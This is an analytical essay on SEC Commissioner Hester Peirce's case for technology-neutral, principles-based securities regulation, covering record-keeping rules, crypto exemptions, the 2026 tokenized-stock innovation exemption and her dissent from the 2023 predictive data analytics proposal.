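# Hester Peirce's opposition to technology-specific rules in financial regulation

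## What does Peirce mean by technology-neutral regulation?

Hester Peirce was a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets, from January 2018 to October 2026. She argued that financial rules should govern what firms do and leave the choice of tools to the firms and their customers. Such rules are technology-neutral, meaning they apply to an activity in the same way whatever tools are used. For example, a ban on lying to investors applies whether the lie is told in a letter, on a phone call or through a trading app.

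Peirce worked on the SEC's staff before she became a commissioner. The agency's biography, *Hester M. Peirce*, lists posts as a staff attorney and as counsel to Paul Atkins, then a commissioner, followed by work for the Senate Banking Committee and research on financial regulation at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. Her second term expired in June 2025, according to The Defiant's *Hester Peirce Bids Farewell to the SEC After Nearly 30 Years*, but commissioners may stay for up to about 18 months if nobody replaces them. Volkova (2026), in *SEC Commissioner Peirce to leave agency*, gave her departure date as October 2. Her departure left Atkins, by then chairman, and Mark Uyeda as the only commissioners.

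A full commission has five members, of whom no more than three may belong to one party (SEC, 2013). They vote on proposed rules, final rules and enforcement cases, and a commissioner who loses can publish a dissent. Under Gary Gensler, the Democratic chair from 2021, many proposals advanced on three-to-two votes, with the two Republicans, Peirce and Uyeda, in the minority, as InvestmentNews' *A legacy of wins built one vote at a time* (2023) reported. But Nawaz, Zimmerman and Ulmer (2025), in *Predicting What's Next For SEC By Looking At Past Dissents*, counted more than 70% of case decisions since 2023 as unanimous. A dissent can still matter after the vote. Roniger, in *Regulatory Dissent*, complained that courts had relied on minority commissioners' dissents and so given the losing side a victory.

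Peirce's argument relies heavily on existing law. Most of that law works by disclosure: a company that sells securities, or a firm that advises on them, must describe honestly what it offers, and the investor then decides. The alternative is merit regulation, in which the state judges whether a product is good enough to be sold. Disclosure also helps with conflicts of interest, where a firm's own gain could keep it from serving its client. Beyond disclosure, the law imposes duties of conduct. An investment adviser owes clients a fiduciary duty, which means putting their interests first, with care and loyalty. Regulation Best Interest, an SEC rule, requires brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest whenever they make a recommendation. Both duties apply whether the advice comes from a person or a program.

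### Two preferences under one name

Peirce usually paired technology neutrality with a preference for principles-based rules over prescriptive ones. A principles-based rule states a duty or result and lets the firm decide how to meet it, while a prescriptive rule specifies the steps, tests or documents required. A rule can be technology-neutral without being principles-based, or the reverse, as four hypothetical versions of a record-keeping rule show.

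| | States a result | Lays down steps |
|---|---|---|
| Any tool | Keep records so that an inspector can recover the original of each one. | Whatever system you use, test it every quarter and file a report on each test. |
| One tool | If you keep records in the cloud, make sure nobody can alter them unnoticed. | Keep records on write-once disks. |

Someone who cares only about neutrality would accept everything in the top row, while someone who cares only about principles would accept everything in the left-hand column. Most of the rules Peirce opposed are in the right-hand column, and the choice of technology mattered in only some of them.

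The SEC adopted the write-once rule in 1997 to stop brokers from secretly changing their electronic records. By 2021, according to Peirce's *Worms and Dinosaurs* (2021), brokers were working with constantly changing data that a static archive could not capture, and many ran one system for business and a second to comply with the rule. "Technology changes faster than regulations do," she wrote, and she asked commenters whether even the proposed replacement was truly neutral. This is probably her strongest example, and her opponents shared her view of the rule. In October 2022, the SEC under Gensler adopted an alternative that lets brokers use any system that can recreate an original record after it has been modified or erased (SEC, *Statement on Final Rule Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements*).

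Data formats are a harder case. In *Statement on Trading and Markets Proposal* (2023), Peirce supported moving from paper to electronic filing but doubted that the rule text should name particular data languages. She noted that one SEC rule had provided for notices by telegram until 2019, and suggested requiring only a format that both people and machines can read. The SEC named the languages anyway, and Peirce and Uyeda voted no (*Dissenting Statement on Electronic Submission of Certain Materials*, 2024). The SEC argued that filings in different languages are harder to compare. This seems right as far as it goes, since a standard is valuable partly because everybody uses the same one. But Peirce had already suggested a way to keep most of that value in 2023. The rule would contain a general requirement, and the agency would specify formats from time to time.

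When a firm and its customers prefer different technologies, Peirce would rely on competition to give customers a choice. In July 2026 the SEC proposed to make electronic delivery of documents the default, with paper for any customer who asks. Peirce backed the proposal in *SEC Commissioner Peirce Discusses Proposed Regulation E-Delivery*, but complained that the SEC still pictured every disclosure as a sheet of paper. She also thought it unnecessary to make firms supply paper on request, since customers who want it would find firms willing to provide it. This approach may be less neutral for customers with few firms to choose from.

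### The premises

The argument rests on several premises, which Peirce stated in different places over the years.

Peirce's broadest premise is about the limits of government power. In her farewell speech, "Peirce Out", which a Columbia Law School blog published in June 2026 as *SEC Commissioner Peirce Speaks at U.S. Chamber of Commerce Capital Markets Summit*, she said that the SEC has only the powers Congress gave it by statute. She added that every mandate overrides somebody's choice, so a government that cares about liberty should use mandates sparingly. She also argued that the statutes rule out merit regulation, so the markets will include products that some commissioners personally dislike.

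In *Through the Looking Glass*, her July 2023 dissent from a proposal on predictive data analytics, Peirce (2023) wrote that the whole premise of disclosure is "that investors can think for themselves." In 2024 she asked whether requiring firms to check that complex products suit self-directed investors would, in effect, confine those investors to simple products. In *Adam's Lib* (2026) she borrowed Adam Smith's warning against the statesman who tries to direct how private people use their capital. Her position combines a claim of right, that adults may take risks with their own money, with a claim of fact, that people given honest information can use it. Evidence about how investors behave could weaken the factual claim without affecting the claim of right.

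The remaining premises are that rules become outdated faster than the things they regulate, as the write-once archive showed, and that the law should punish fraud without blaming the tool used to commit it. Peirce made the second point in *Protecting and Respecting Investors* (2024), remarks to the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee. She argued that the proper response to boiler rooms, where salespeople push dubious shares by phone, has never been "to blame the telephone" and look for ways to limit its use. She said regulators should treat social media and trading apps the same way, by educating investors and punishing unscrupulous brokers and advisers. The comparison is persuasive where a new tool simply carries a swindler's words to more people, but weaker where the tool helps decide what the customer sees, which a telephone does not do.

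Only these last two premises concern technology. The others count against almost any new rule, including the climate disclosure rules that Peirce said in the farewell speech went beyond the SEC's statutes. They also do not always support neutrality. If Congress ordered the SEC to write a rule for one particular tool, the premise about power would require the agency to write it. A reader can therefore accept that rules should not name tools and still reject the wider case for a more restrained SEC.

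### The charge of overreach

The wider case appears in Peirce's March 2023 dissent on Regulation SCI, the rule that governs the computer systems behind the securities markets. The SEC proposed to extend the rule to more firms, including certain brokers, and to add detail on how firms update their systems, how they manage outside suppliers, and how often they must run penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break in. Peirce opposed the proposal even though it was neutral, in the terms used above, because it favored no technology over another. It was also prescriptive.

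Her reasons, in *Comments on Proposed Expansion of Regulation SCI* (2023), were mostly practical. A principles-based rule would set clear outcomes and let firms decide how to reach them. A detailed rule could turn real security work into "compliance theater", because firms would put satisfying the SEC's list ahead of finding the risks they actually face. The SEC estimated that the paperwork would cost almost $50 million a year, which she thought was far too low. She also said that a firm could face liability for managing a contract with a more reliable outside supplier in the wrong way, so it might keep the work in-house even where that is riskier for investors.

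The proposal even suggested contract terms between regulated firms and their suppliers. Peirce also saw this as an attempt to reach cloud providers, which Congress had not authorized the SEC to regulate. The duties would still have fallen formally on the regulated firms, so her objection is to the rule's effect.

Peirce said that large firms already have market, reputational and regulatory reasons to keep their systems running, and conceded that a rule to strengthen those reasons is not objectionable in itself. But when a system at the center of the market fails, much of the loss falls on others, so a firm acting in its own interest will tend to spend too little on preventing failure. This supports some binding standard, but it does not settle whether the SEC should also fix how often the tests are run.

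"Peirce Out" extended the criticism from one proposal to the SEC's habit of pushing laws to their limits, which Peirce warned could lead the agency to exceed its authority. One example was the SEC's aggressive reading of the word "dealer", which determines who must register with the agency as a securities dealer; a federal court in Texas ruled against the SEC in November 2024. Another was Rule 15c2-11, which bars brokers from publishing price quotations without specified information. The rule was written with shares in mind, but the SEC later read it to cover bonds as well. Peirce also cited the requirement that companies keep "internal accounting controls", which the SEC had used against companies whose failings had little to do with accounting.

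These examples vary in strength. A court independent of the SEC disagreed with its reading of "dealer", which is good evidence of overreach. The SEC itself proposed to undo its reading of Rule 15c2-11 in March 2026, under a chairman who had once employed Peirce as counsel, which shows a change of majority at least as much as an error. In each example the SEC stretched a legal text, and the complaint does not depend on the SEC having singled out a particular tool.

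### Clear lines without detailed rules

One difficulty with this approach is that broad principles leave firms unsure what is allowed. When the SEC writes few detailed rules, firms often first learn what "best interest" requires in a new situation from an enforcement case. Yet Peirce was among the sharpest critics of making policy that way. In July 2021 the SEC settled with Coinschedule, a website that had taken undisclosed payment for promoting digital tokens. Peirce and Roisman agreed in their statement *In the Matter of Coinschedule* that this broke the law, but objected that the order called some of the site's 2,500 tokens securities without identifying them. They wanted the SEC to provide "clear regulatory guideposts" before bringing enforcement cases. They also faulted earlier staff guidance for listing many factors without weighting them.

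That last complaint is in tension with a preference for principles, because open-ended standards usually produce long lists of unweighted factors. Making policy through enforcement is also generally lawful. The law review article *Regulation by Enforcement* finds that agencies are mostly free to choose between rules and cases, though courts have said little about cases that replace detailed rule-making entirely. Cases are quicker and cheaper than rules, but they involve less public comment and affect some firms while leaving others alone. Peirce's objection is therefore strongest as an argument about fairness.

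Peirce proposed ways to give firms clarity without relying on new rules. In her 2024 speech *At the SEC: Nothing but Crickets*, she said that firms bringing new ideas to the agency now met with silence, and she blamed the commission's leadership and a punishing schedule of new rules. She called for fewer rules, more public roundtables, and staff free to work out how existing rules apply to new technologies, weighing the harm of blocking a product as well as the harm of allowing it. Two months later she added exemptive relief, which lets a firm act without meeting a stated rule, usually on conditions. The SEC would write new rules last, after it had identified a problem for them to solve.

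Lynn Turner, the SEC's chief accountant from 1998 to 2001, said that Peirce wanted everything to go through official rule-making, which he thought would cripple the agency (Sloan, 2024, *SEC commissioner lets rip on chairman Gary Gensler's leadership for 'stilted communication'*, Fortune). Even no-action letters, in which staff tell a firm whether they would recommend enforcement action over a plan, would then need a vote of the whole commission, so firms would wait longer for answers.

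This reading of the speech is mistaken. Peirce said that much of the SEC's daily work does not need to go through formal rule-making, and she cited with approval a former SEC secretary who thought it would be "a disastrous outcome" for commissioners to micromanage the staff. She did want the full commission to consider guidance that broadly governs the market, such as a 2022 staff bulletin on accounting for crypto assets held for customers.

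Part of Turner's worry still holds after the correction, though. A staff answer to one firm becomes a guide for the next, and nobody can say exactly when it starts to govern the market. The more of these answers the commission must approve, the slower they come, and the system had no spare capacity. Sloan reported that no-action letters fell from 224 in 2021 to 116 in 2023, which may mean that firms had stopped asking, as Peirce believed, or that an overstretched staff had stopped answering. Either way, her remedy depends on an SEC that wants to talk to firms. By her own account, the agency's leaders set the tone, so a new chair can take away guidance and exemptions more easily than a rule.

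## Is Peirce's support for crypto exemptions technology-neutral?

On September 17, 2026, two weeks before Peirce left the SEC, the agency granted the kind of exemptive relief she had sought for years. Its order, which the SEC calls the innovation exemption, lets some venues trade tokenized securities without registering as exchanges. A tokenized security is a share or other security in the form of a digital token on a blockchain, a shared transaction ledger. Peirce, who had led the SEC's Crypto Task Force, backed the order. Only firms that use blockchains can benefit from it, which is awkward given her view that the law should ignore which technology a firm uses.

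### Function before form

In *Beaches and Bitcoin*, a May 2018 speech, Peirce argued that regulators should classify a financial instrument by what it does. On this view, the technology neither makes an instrument a security nor prevents it from being one. In her example, a company sells tokens to pay for an arcade it has not yet built. If the buyers hope to profit, the sale looks like a securities offering. Once the arcade is open, the same token may be only a way to pay for a game.

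Peirce was less enthusiastic in that speech about special arrangements for innovators. In a regulatory sandbox, an agency lets firms test new products on real customers under its supervision, often with lighter rules. She preferred to see the regulator as a lifeguard, who watches the beach, answers questions and steps in when somebody is in danger. She feared that a regulator working alongside firms would start directing their designs and guessing which products deserved to succeed. She did not rule sandboxes out, and said some seemed to work well, but added that the SEC's role was not "to hand out permission slips for innovation."

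Less than two years later, Peirce proposed special relief herself in "Running on Empty", a February 2020 speech that a Columbia Law School blog published as *SEC Commissioner Peirce Offers Proposal to Fill Gap Between Regulation and Decentralization*. Under SEC v. Howey, a 1946 Supreme Court decision, a scheme is a security if people invest in a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. Peirce said the founders of a token network need to get tokens to many users before the network can run without its founders. But while the founders are still running it, the tokens may count as securities, which limits who can hold and trade them. Her safe harbor would have exempted founders from registration for three years. They would have had to publish their source code, plans and token holdings and disclose large sales by team members, and they would have remained subject to antifraud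 laws.

The Block's *The SEC meets decentralization theater with safe harbors for token sales* questioned why one area of technology needed "its own special place" in securities law. Peirce had a good answer in 2020. It was unclear whether the tokens covered by her safe harbor were securities, and she excluded "debt or equity securities masquerading as tokens." That answer does not apply to the 2026 exemption, because it covers listed stocks.

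Peirce found a better justification for crypto exemptions in the SEC's attempt to widen the definition of an exchange. Goodwin's *SEC's ATS Re-proposal Doubles Down on DeFi and Digital Asset Regulation* (2023) pointed out that the original proposal, from January 2022, did not mention crypto. But its loose wording worried developers of decentralized finance (DeFi), in which software carries out trades with no firm in the middle. The SEC confirmed their fears in April 2023, when it voted three to two to reopen the proposal for comment and discussed DeFi directly. In her dissent, *Rendering Innovation Kaput* (2023), Peirce objected that the "group of persons" who might have to register could include programmers and the people whose computers process a blockchain's transactions. She doubted that any such group could meet the requirements.

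Her precedent was the Delta system, which traded options on government securities around 1990. Delta could not have registered as an exchange, because the rules then required an exchange to be controlled by members who were registered brokers. The SEC read "exchange" more narrowly and let Delta operate, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision. SEC staff then cleared other new trading systems one at a time until 1998, when the agency adopted Regulation ATS, a set of rules tailored to alternative trading systems. A rule that names no technology can therefore still be impossible for a new kind of business to follow. Relief for a few newcomers can also lead to a general rule, although in this case it took almost nine years.

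### The principles in "Base Case"

By June 2026 Peirce had turned these arguments into a list of principles. In *Base Case* (2026), a talk to blockchain researchers at Princeton, she said that regulation should "govern conduct, not proximity to the conduct." She used a telephone analogy, as she had in her 2024 remarks about trading apps. She argued that a phone company does not become a broker because its lines carry stock tips, and that people who only process a blockchain's transactions by fixed, open rules likewise should not have to register with the SEC. She added that blockchains, like the internet, have many uses besides trading securities, and that the SEC has no general power over infrastructure.

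This principle is technology-neutral because it would protect an internet provider as readily as a blockchain. But Peirce accepted that securities regulation may be appropriate when a central firm holds or has discretion over other people's money or securities, even if the firm works on a blockchain.

Peirce complained that the SEC's rulebook deals almost entirely with intermediaries such as brokers, dealers, exchanges and clearinghouses. Regulators faced with new software therefore look for an intermediary, whether or not there is one. She asked who would register if many people traded through a program that nobody controls.

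Peirce also said that technology can sometimes stand in for regulation. This is harder to reconcile with neutrality because it makes a firm's legal duties depend on its tools. Many rules exist because a middleman could misuse customers' assets or favor one customer over another. If a program treats everyone alike and no single party can change it, some of those rules are less necessary. A neutral version of this argument would exempt anyone who removes a danger, by whatever means, from the rule against it, but somebody would still have to check that the danger was gone. Software may also remove the risk of a dishonest middleman while leaving customers exposed to programming mistakes. In the same talk, Peirce urged her audience to prevent further hacks of DeFi programs and to audit code before customers use it.

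### What the exemption allows

The innovation exemption covers venues that use automated market makers, programs that trade from a pool of assets at a price set by a formula. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 tokenized shares and $100,000 in stablecoins, tokens designed to hold a steady dollar value. One common formula keeps the product of the two amounts constant. Ignoring fees, a customer who takes out 10 shares must put in about $1,010, or $101 a share, and the next buyer will pay a little more. Nobody has posted an offer at $101, which, as Morrison Foerster's *SEC Issues Innovation Exemption for On-Chain Trading of Tokenized NMS Stocks* (2026) explained, makes it difficult to apply rules about posted prices and order books without overhauling the system.

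The order contains two exemptions. The first excludes qualifying venues, called tokenized securities venues, from the legal definition of an exchange. They need not register as exchanges or use Regulation ATS, and most of the rules that link the stock markets do not apply to their trading. The second excludes certain firms that use their own capital to supply a pool with tokenized stock from the definition of a dealer. The SEC said that supplying a pool does not by itself make a firm a dealer, so this exemption matters most to firms that also do things dealers do, such as quoting prices to customers or agreeing to keep capital in the pool.

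Only exchange-listed stocks, which the order calls National Market System (NMS) stocks, qualify. The company or an unaffiliated third party may create the token, but the holder must have the same rights as an ordinary shareholder, including votes and dividends. WilmerHale's *The Innovation Exemption Arrives* (2026) noted that this requirement excludes synthetic tokens, which give exposure to a share's price without the share itself. The tokens can trade against one another, tokenized money market funds, and some crypto assets that are not securities, including certain stablecoins. The relief covers resale but not a company's first sale of its shares.

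The conditions are extensive. The SEC's press release, which Mark (2026) reposted as *SEC Issues "Innovation Exemption" to Facilitate the Trading of Tokenized NMS Stock*, lists the main ones:

- The venue's trading programs must run on a public blockchain that is open to anyone, and outsiders must be able to audit the code. The venue itself may admit only participants who meet its standards.
- The order caps the number of stocks on each venue and the volume of trading.
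- If a third party has created the token, the company whose stock it is must receive notice and a chance to object.
- When the main exchange stops trading in a stock, the venue must stop too.

Morrison Foerster added that venues must report trades publicly soon after they happen, must keep records for the SEC, and cannot lend participants money to buy tokenized stock. Fraud and manipulation remain illegal. Both exemptions took effect on the day of the order and expire after five years.

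### The same share under different rules

In *Enchanting, but Not Magical* (July 2025), Peirce wrote that "tokenized securities are still securities" and that the same legal requirements apply on and off a blockchain, though she also offered exemptions where a technology's unique features warranted them. Better Markets, which campaigns for stronger financial regulation, quoted her with approval in its fact sheet *Tokenization Is Not Crypto* (2026), six months before the order.

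If a tokenized share is still a share, the venue that trades it should presumably follow the same rules. SIFMA, the trade association for brokers, investment banks and asset managers, argued this in detail in *Regarding Requests for Exemptive Relief from the Federal Securities Laws* (2025). It wanted technology-neutral regulation and warned that broad exemptions could create "parallel, but unequal" markets in identical assets. The same company's stock might trade at different prices in each market, and investors in the less protected one would bear the risk. SIFMA argued that a firm that matches orders and collects fees does the same job whether or not it uses a blockchain.

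SIFMA's members have money at stake, because they pay to comply with rules that don't apply to the new venues, and brokers earn nothing from investors who trade without them. But many members are also developing tokenized products of their own, so they are not simply defending an older technology. SIFMA was also willing to accept narrow relief, with caps and time limits, from rules that do not fit. It opposed exempting whole classes of firms from the definitions of exchange and dealer, as the order does.

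SIFMA's evidence is weaker than its principle. It pointed to October 10, 2025, when news of tariffs set off a worldwide sell-off. Crypto traders reportedly lost around $19 billion on positions funded with borrowed money, while US stock trading stayed orderly and the S&P 500 fell about 3%. SIFMA credited much of that stability to stock market protections. But bitcoin is more volatile than an index of large companies under any rules. The exemption also bans venues from lending and requires them to follow the main exchange's trading halts.

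SIFMA also objected to the procedure, complaining in an October 19 letter, *SEC Innovation Exemption for Tokenized NMS Stocks and Distributed Ledger Trading Venues* (2026), that the order took effect before anyone could comment. Several venues had already published notices and could open within 30 days. SIFMA asked the SEC to require a company's consent before a third party's version of its stock could trade. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce was friendlier in *U.S. Chamber Welcomes SEC Digital Asset Exemption, Calls for Final Rulemaking* (2026), but wanted public notice and comment before the SEC made any part of the program permanent.

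The procedural complaint is particularly uncomfortable for Peirce, who in her 2023 dissent accused the SEC of treating public comment "not as a conversation, but as a threat." In 1996 Congress gave the SEC power to grant exemptions, and the order invited comments on all its terms. But SIFMA is probably right that early design choices will shape the market well before a permanent rule exists, so comments matter less once venues are open.

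### Removing a misfit or favoring a tool

Peirce's defense is that if the SEC wrote its rules for markets full of intermediaries, applying them unchanged to software favors the older design, and an exemption corrects the imbalance. She also stressed how little the relief covers, promising a "narrower" exemption in March 2026, according to The Block's *SEC working on 'narrower' exemption for tokenized securities* (2026). She later complained of "hyperbole" about the plan and said it would cover only digital versions of existing shares, as The Defiant's *SEC Commissioner Peirce Clarifies Scope of Proposed Innovation Exemption* reported. She also did not think newcomers deserved "a pass on compliance", as Katten's *SEC Commissioner Peirce Addresses Industry* (2026) put it.

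The argument about the rulebook works well for pricing. Rules that protect quotations don't fit pricing by formula, which involves no posted quotations, so relief from them solves a real problem. SIFMA's version of neutrality is too strict here. Its *SEC RFI on Exchanges, ATSs, and Tokenized Securities* starts from the assumption that existing trading rules should apply in full "regardless of the technology used", which could keep out a design only because the SEC had not foreseen it.

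The argument works less well for registration as a whole. Peirce had asked who would register if nobody controls the system, but an operator does control a tokenized securities venue. It sets admission standards, makes stocks available, discloses fees and stops trading when it must. That operator may need different rules from a traditional exchange, but the exemption cannot be justified by the absence of an intermediary.

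The relief for dealers is also technology-neutral in some cases but not others. A firm that only leaves its own shares in a pool hardly resembles a dealer. A firm that also quotes prices to customers may be doing a dealer's work. If it did this as a regular business in ordinary shares, it would generally have to register, so its exemption depends on the technology it uses.

The caps and the expiry date limit the harm if the experiment goes badly, but even a small preference for one technology is not neutral. The order also restricts who can use it more than it restricts which rules it removes. The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee had recommended relief rule by rule, The Block reported. The SEC instead granted an exemption from the definition of "exchange", which removes the exchange rules together, and then added selected protections back as conditions. Excluding synthetic tokens protects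 investors, but it also strengthens SIFMA's main argument, because every remaining token carries the same rights as the ordinary share.

A simple test of neutrality is to imagine the same venue without a blockchain. A firm might run an automated market maker for ordinary listed shares on its own servers, publish its code and every trade, check its customers and accept all the caps. It would have the same trouble with rules about posted prices, but it could not use the exemption. A public blockchain is useful here because outsiders can check the record for themselves, but the SEC could have required that ability and let firms decide how to provide it. Peirce favored that approach when she criticized the write-once rule for brokers' records.

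At least part of the problem had a more neutral remedy. In June 2026 Peirce backed the repeal of Rule 611, which generally stops a venue from trading at a worse price than one displayed elsewhere. Basu (2026) reports in *SEC's Hester Peirce Says Rule 611 Has Outlived Its Usefulness* that she thought the rule had made markets more complex and blockchain trading harder. Repeal would help blockchain venues by removing the rule for everyone.

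The best argument for the exemption is that general reform sometimes has to begin with an experiment. According to WilmerHale, Uyeda argued this when the SEC issued the order, citing money market funds and exchange-traded funds as products that grew out of earlier exemptions. Peirce likewise saw a chance to watch how tokenized stocks trade and how the old and new markets affect each other. She is now closer to the sandbox approach than she was in 2018, and Morrison Foerster's *U.S. SEC Considers Conditional Exemption for Tokenized Securities* reported that she had sought advice from people who designed sandboxes abroad. This is a reasonable defense of temporarily favoring one technology, and the policy would become neutral if the SEC used what it learned to write a rule for any venue with the same features, as it did after Delta.

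## How did Peirce apply the argument to AI?

Three years before the innovation exemption gave users of one technology lighter rules, Peirce accused the SEC of planning heavier rules for users of another. On July 26, 2023, the agency voted three to two to propose rules on the software that brokers and investment advisers use with investors, JD Supra reported. The proposal's title used the term "predictive data analytics", which means searching large data sets for patterns that help predict what will happen. The SEC feared that such software could put a firm's interests ahead of its customers', and do so quickly and on a large scale.

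### The proposal step by step

The SEC set out the duties in its release *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023). They applied to any "covered technology", meaning a function, algorithm, model or similar process that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs investment-related behaviors or outcomes." The definition included machine learning and large language models, but also lookup tables and other fairly simple tools.

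A firm had duties only when it used the technology in an "investor interaction". The term covered advice, advertising, information sent to investors and trades an adviser made in a client's account. A broker who consulted a model privately and then emailed a recommendation was using it in an investor interaction. The SEC left out administrative contact, such as a chatbot that resets passwords, back-office work, such as routing orders, and web pages that only show an investor's balance and past performance.

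Under the proposal's definition, a conflict of interest existed whenever a covered technology took into account any interest of the firm or of a person working for it, even if that interest was one factor among thousands and never changed the result. The SEC reasoned that a firm could not separate the harmless factors from the harmful ones without first looking at all of them.

The firm first had to evaluate each covered technology for conflicts, including in reasonably foreseeable uses. It had to test the technology before first using it, before any material change, and periodically after that. The SEC did not prescribe a method or a timetable. A firm might read the source code, or compare the results with and without a factor that favored the firm. It might need to test more often if a model was prone to drift, which happens when the data the model is used on differ from its training data.

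Next, the firm had to decide whether each conflict put the firm's interest ahead of investors'. If one did, the firm had to promptly eliminate it or neutralize its effect. The firm could eliminate a conflict by removing the data that favored the firm, or neutralize it by giving more weight to factors that favored the investor. Telling the investor about the conflict would not be enough. The SEC made an exception for conflicts that arose only because a firm wanted people to open accounts.

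The firm also needed written policies describing how it carried out each step and how each covered technology worked, and it had to review the policies at least once a year. It had to keep a list of its covered technologies, records of its tests, and a note of each time anyone altered, overrode or disabled a covered technology.

### A spreadsheet under the proposal

One of the SEC's examples was a spreadsheet that recommends how investors should divide their money among types of assets, based on past links between business cycles and market returns. Its model is a covered technology because it guides investment decisions. An adviser who passes on the results to an investor, even in person, is using the model in an investor interaction.

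The SEC said that a firm with simple tools could take simple steps. For the spreadsheet, that might mean checking whether it gives weight to anything that benefits the firm, such as revenue. Suppose the spreadsheet is also used to choose between two bond funds by their expected return after fees. The firm's own fund scores 3.8 and a cheaper outside fund scores 4.0, but the firm can add a bonus to its own fund's score.

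| Bonus | Firm's own fund | Outside fund | What the firm would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 | 4.0 | Record the evaluation and keep written policies. There is no conflict. |
| 0.1 | 3.9 | 4.0 | Record a conflict, and check whether the bonus would ever change the choice. |
| 0.3 | 4.1 | 4.0 | Eliminate the conflict or neutralize its effect. |

In the last case, the firm could delete the bonus or give low fees enough extra weight that the outside fund comes out ahead again. In the first case, the firm's interests aren't a factor in the spreadsheet at all, but the firm still has to test it, describe it in writing and review its policies every year.

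### The dissent

Peirce voted against the SEC's proposal. The SEC called it "technology neutral" because it did not tell firms which tools to use. Peirce first objected to that label, arguing in *Through the Looking Glass* that a rule is not neutral if it puts certain kinds of technology through a uniquely burdensome review. She described the aim as "banning technologies we do not like" and noted that the SEC expected some firms to give up automated advice because of the cost.

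"Banning" is closest to accurate for black boxes, models whose reasoning nobody can trace, but it is too strong for most of the tools. The SEC said that firms using black boxes probably could not comply, though they might if they added features that explained the results or restricted how employees used the models.

But her basic point seems right. Two advisers might favor their own firm's funds, one out of habit and the other because a model ranks those funds first. Existing law covers both, and both could often address the conflict by fully disclosing it and getting the client's informed consent. The proposal would have removed that option only for the second adviser, who alone would also have had to test and document the source of the advice. The neutrality standard that counts against the blockchain exemption therefore counts against this rule too.

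Peirce's second complaint was that the definition's limits were unclear. She thought it could cover spreadsheets, common software, mathematical formulas and statistical tools. The SEC set some limits, but they were hard to apply. The rules didn't cover a chatbot that only gave a branch's opening hours, but if it also discussed whether to buy a particular share, they applied and the firm had to consider everything the chatbot did. The SEC also asked commenters whether it should exclude a model trained on every book in English.

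Peirce was most troubled that disclosure would no longer serve as a remedy. She accused the SEC of treating investors as "powerless pawns" who could not resist technology designed around their psychology, and she asked whether it would next make decisions for people it thought incapable of making their own. She also thought the SEC was hinting that some investors were especially vulnerable because of their sex, age or height. The footnote she cited says only that such traits help predict people's attitudes to risk.

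Peirce also overstated what the rule would require. She wrote that a firm would have to eliminate or neutralize any conflict it found, but this requirement would have applied only if the firm determined that the conflict put its own interest first. Firms could still have handled other conflicts through disclosure. Existing rules also already went beyond disclosure. Regulation Best Interest made brokers eliminate some conflicts, including sales contests tied to particular securities over a limited period. The proposal would have extended this approach to a far larger and less definite group of conflicts, which supports a more modest objection than the one she made.

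Peirce also argued that the rule was unnecessary. Advisers already owed a fiduciary duty, and brokers were subject to Regulation Best Interest and to the rules of FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body. Firms therefore had to identify and address conflicts in their software, and the SEC could pursue those that did not. For newer problems, such as AI that adapts as it is used, she suggested guidance or a roundtable. Her argument is stronger for advisers than for brokers, because Regulation Best Interest covers only recommendations. She also asked whether the SEC had the legal authority to go further.

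Peirce also objected that a firm could never be confident it had tested enough, after the SEC warned that one conflicted factor among thousands might not show up without tests. This was a serious concern because a firm would have been liable for conflicts it reasonably should have found as well as those it did find. But the objection was slightly awkward given her preference for principles-based rules. The SEC had left the method and frequency of testing to each firm, as she usually wanted, and she complained that firms would not know what examiners expected.

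Peirce replied that the flexibility was not real. Whenever the SEC offered firms a choice, she said, it added a "provided" or a "however". Much of the release fits that description. Firms would have had to meet an open-ended standard for finding conflicts and also produce a long list of required documents, so they would have faced both the uncertainty of a principle and the paperwork of a prescriptive rule.

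Finally, she argued that small firms would give up useful tools. The SEC estimated that compliance would take a firm with simple technology 25 hours at first and 12.5 hours a year after that, and a firm with complex technology 350 hours and then 175 hours a year. Peirce said she found these numbers hard to reconcile with the work the SEC described, and asked what a firm with simple technology would look like. She offered no estimate of her own. But even on the SEC's figures, a firm with complex technology would have needed almost nine 40-hour weeks for initial compliance, which is a lot for an adviser with a handful of employees. The SEC accepted that the rules could make it harder for smaller firms to compete, but decided against easier terms for them because investors use small firms as well as large ones.

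Uyeda, the other dissenter, agreed that the rule was unnecessary and called its reach "breathtakingly broad" in his *Statement on the Proposals*. He thought it might cover a desktop calculator or even an abacus. But he said that if the SEC was worried about contact between brokers and customers that Regulation Best Interest didn't cover, it should have written a narrower rule for that contact.

### Too broad, or aimed at AI?

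Peirce complained that the proposal covered nearly everything and that it was hostile to AI. These complaints seem to conflict, because a rule that also covers spreadsheets and formulas does not single out AI. Peirce raised the problem herself, asking the staff whether such a broad definition might make the rule neutral after all.

The two complaints can both be true, since a rule may cover many tools and still require much more work for some of them. A spreadsheet and a neural network were both covered technologies, but the SEC estimated that complex technology would require 14 times as many hours as simple technology. Peirce could reasonably say that most of the burden would fall on AI.

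That difference alone is weak evidence of hostility, though, because any duty to understand the advice a firm gives will cost more to meet when the advice comes from a model with millions of inputs. This is also true of the fiduciary duty, which Peirce regarded as sufficient. Her case is stronger when she compares firms that use a covered technology with firms that use none, as with the two advisers above.

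The complaints also have opposite remedies. The SEC asked whether it should limit the definition to predictive data analytics and AI, which would have excluded spreadsheets but made the rule openly technology-specific. Applying the same duties to every conflict, whatever its source, would have been technology-neutral but far more expensive. Uyeda's narrower rule might have avoided both problems if the SEC had based it on how brokers prompt customers to trade, regardless of the tools they use. Peirce did not propose such a rule, and said no standalone rule was needed.

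### Guidance first

The SEC never adopted the proposal, and its withdrawal took effect on June 17, 2025. In the withdrawal notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), the SEC said it would publish a new proposal if it returned to the subject. Proskauer's *SEC Withdraws Fourteen Rule Proposals* (2025) noted that most observers had already doubted that the new commission would adopt any of the fourteen, which included an expansion of Regulation SCI that Peirce had also opposed. Because the withdrawals followed a change in the commission's majority, they are weak evidence of whether her arguments were right.

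In her June 2024 remarks, *Protecting and Respecting Investors*, Peirce called for exemptive relief with firms that adopt AI in mind, and she asked the SEC to help them meet their existing duties. She also wanted the agency to stay "agnostic as to which innovations and innovators succeed." As with blockchains, these aims could conflict, because an exemption available only to firms that use AI would favor AI. Guidance on how an existing duty applies to AI would not favor it. She did not name a rule from which AI firms needed relief.

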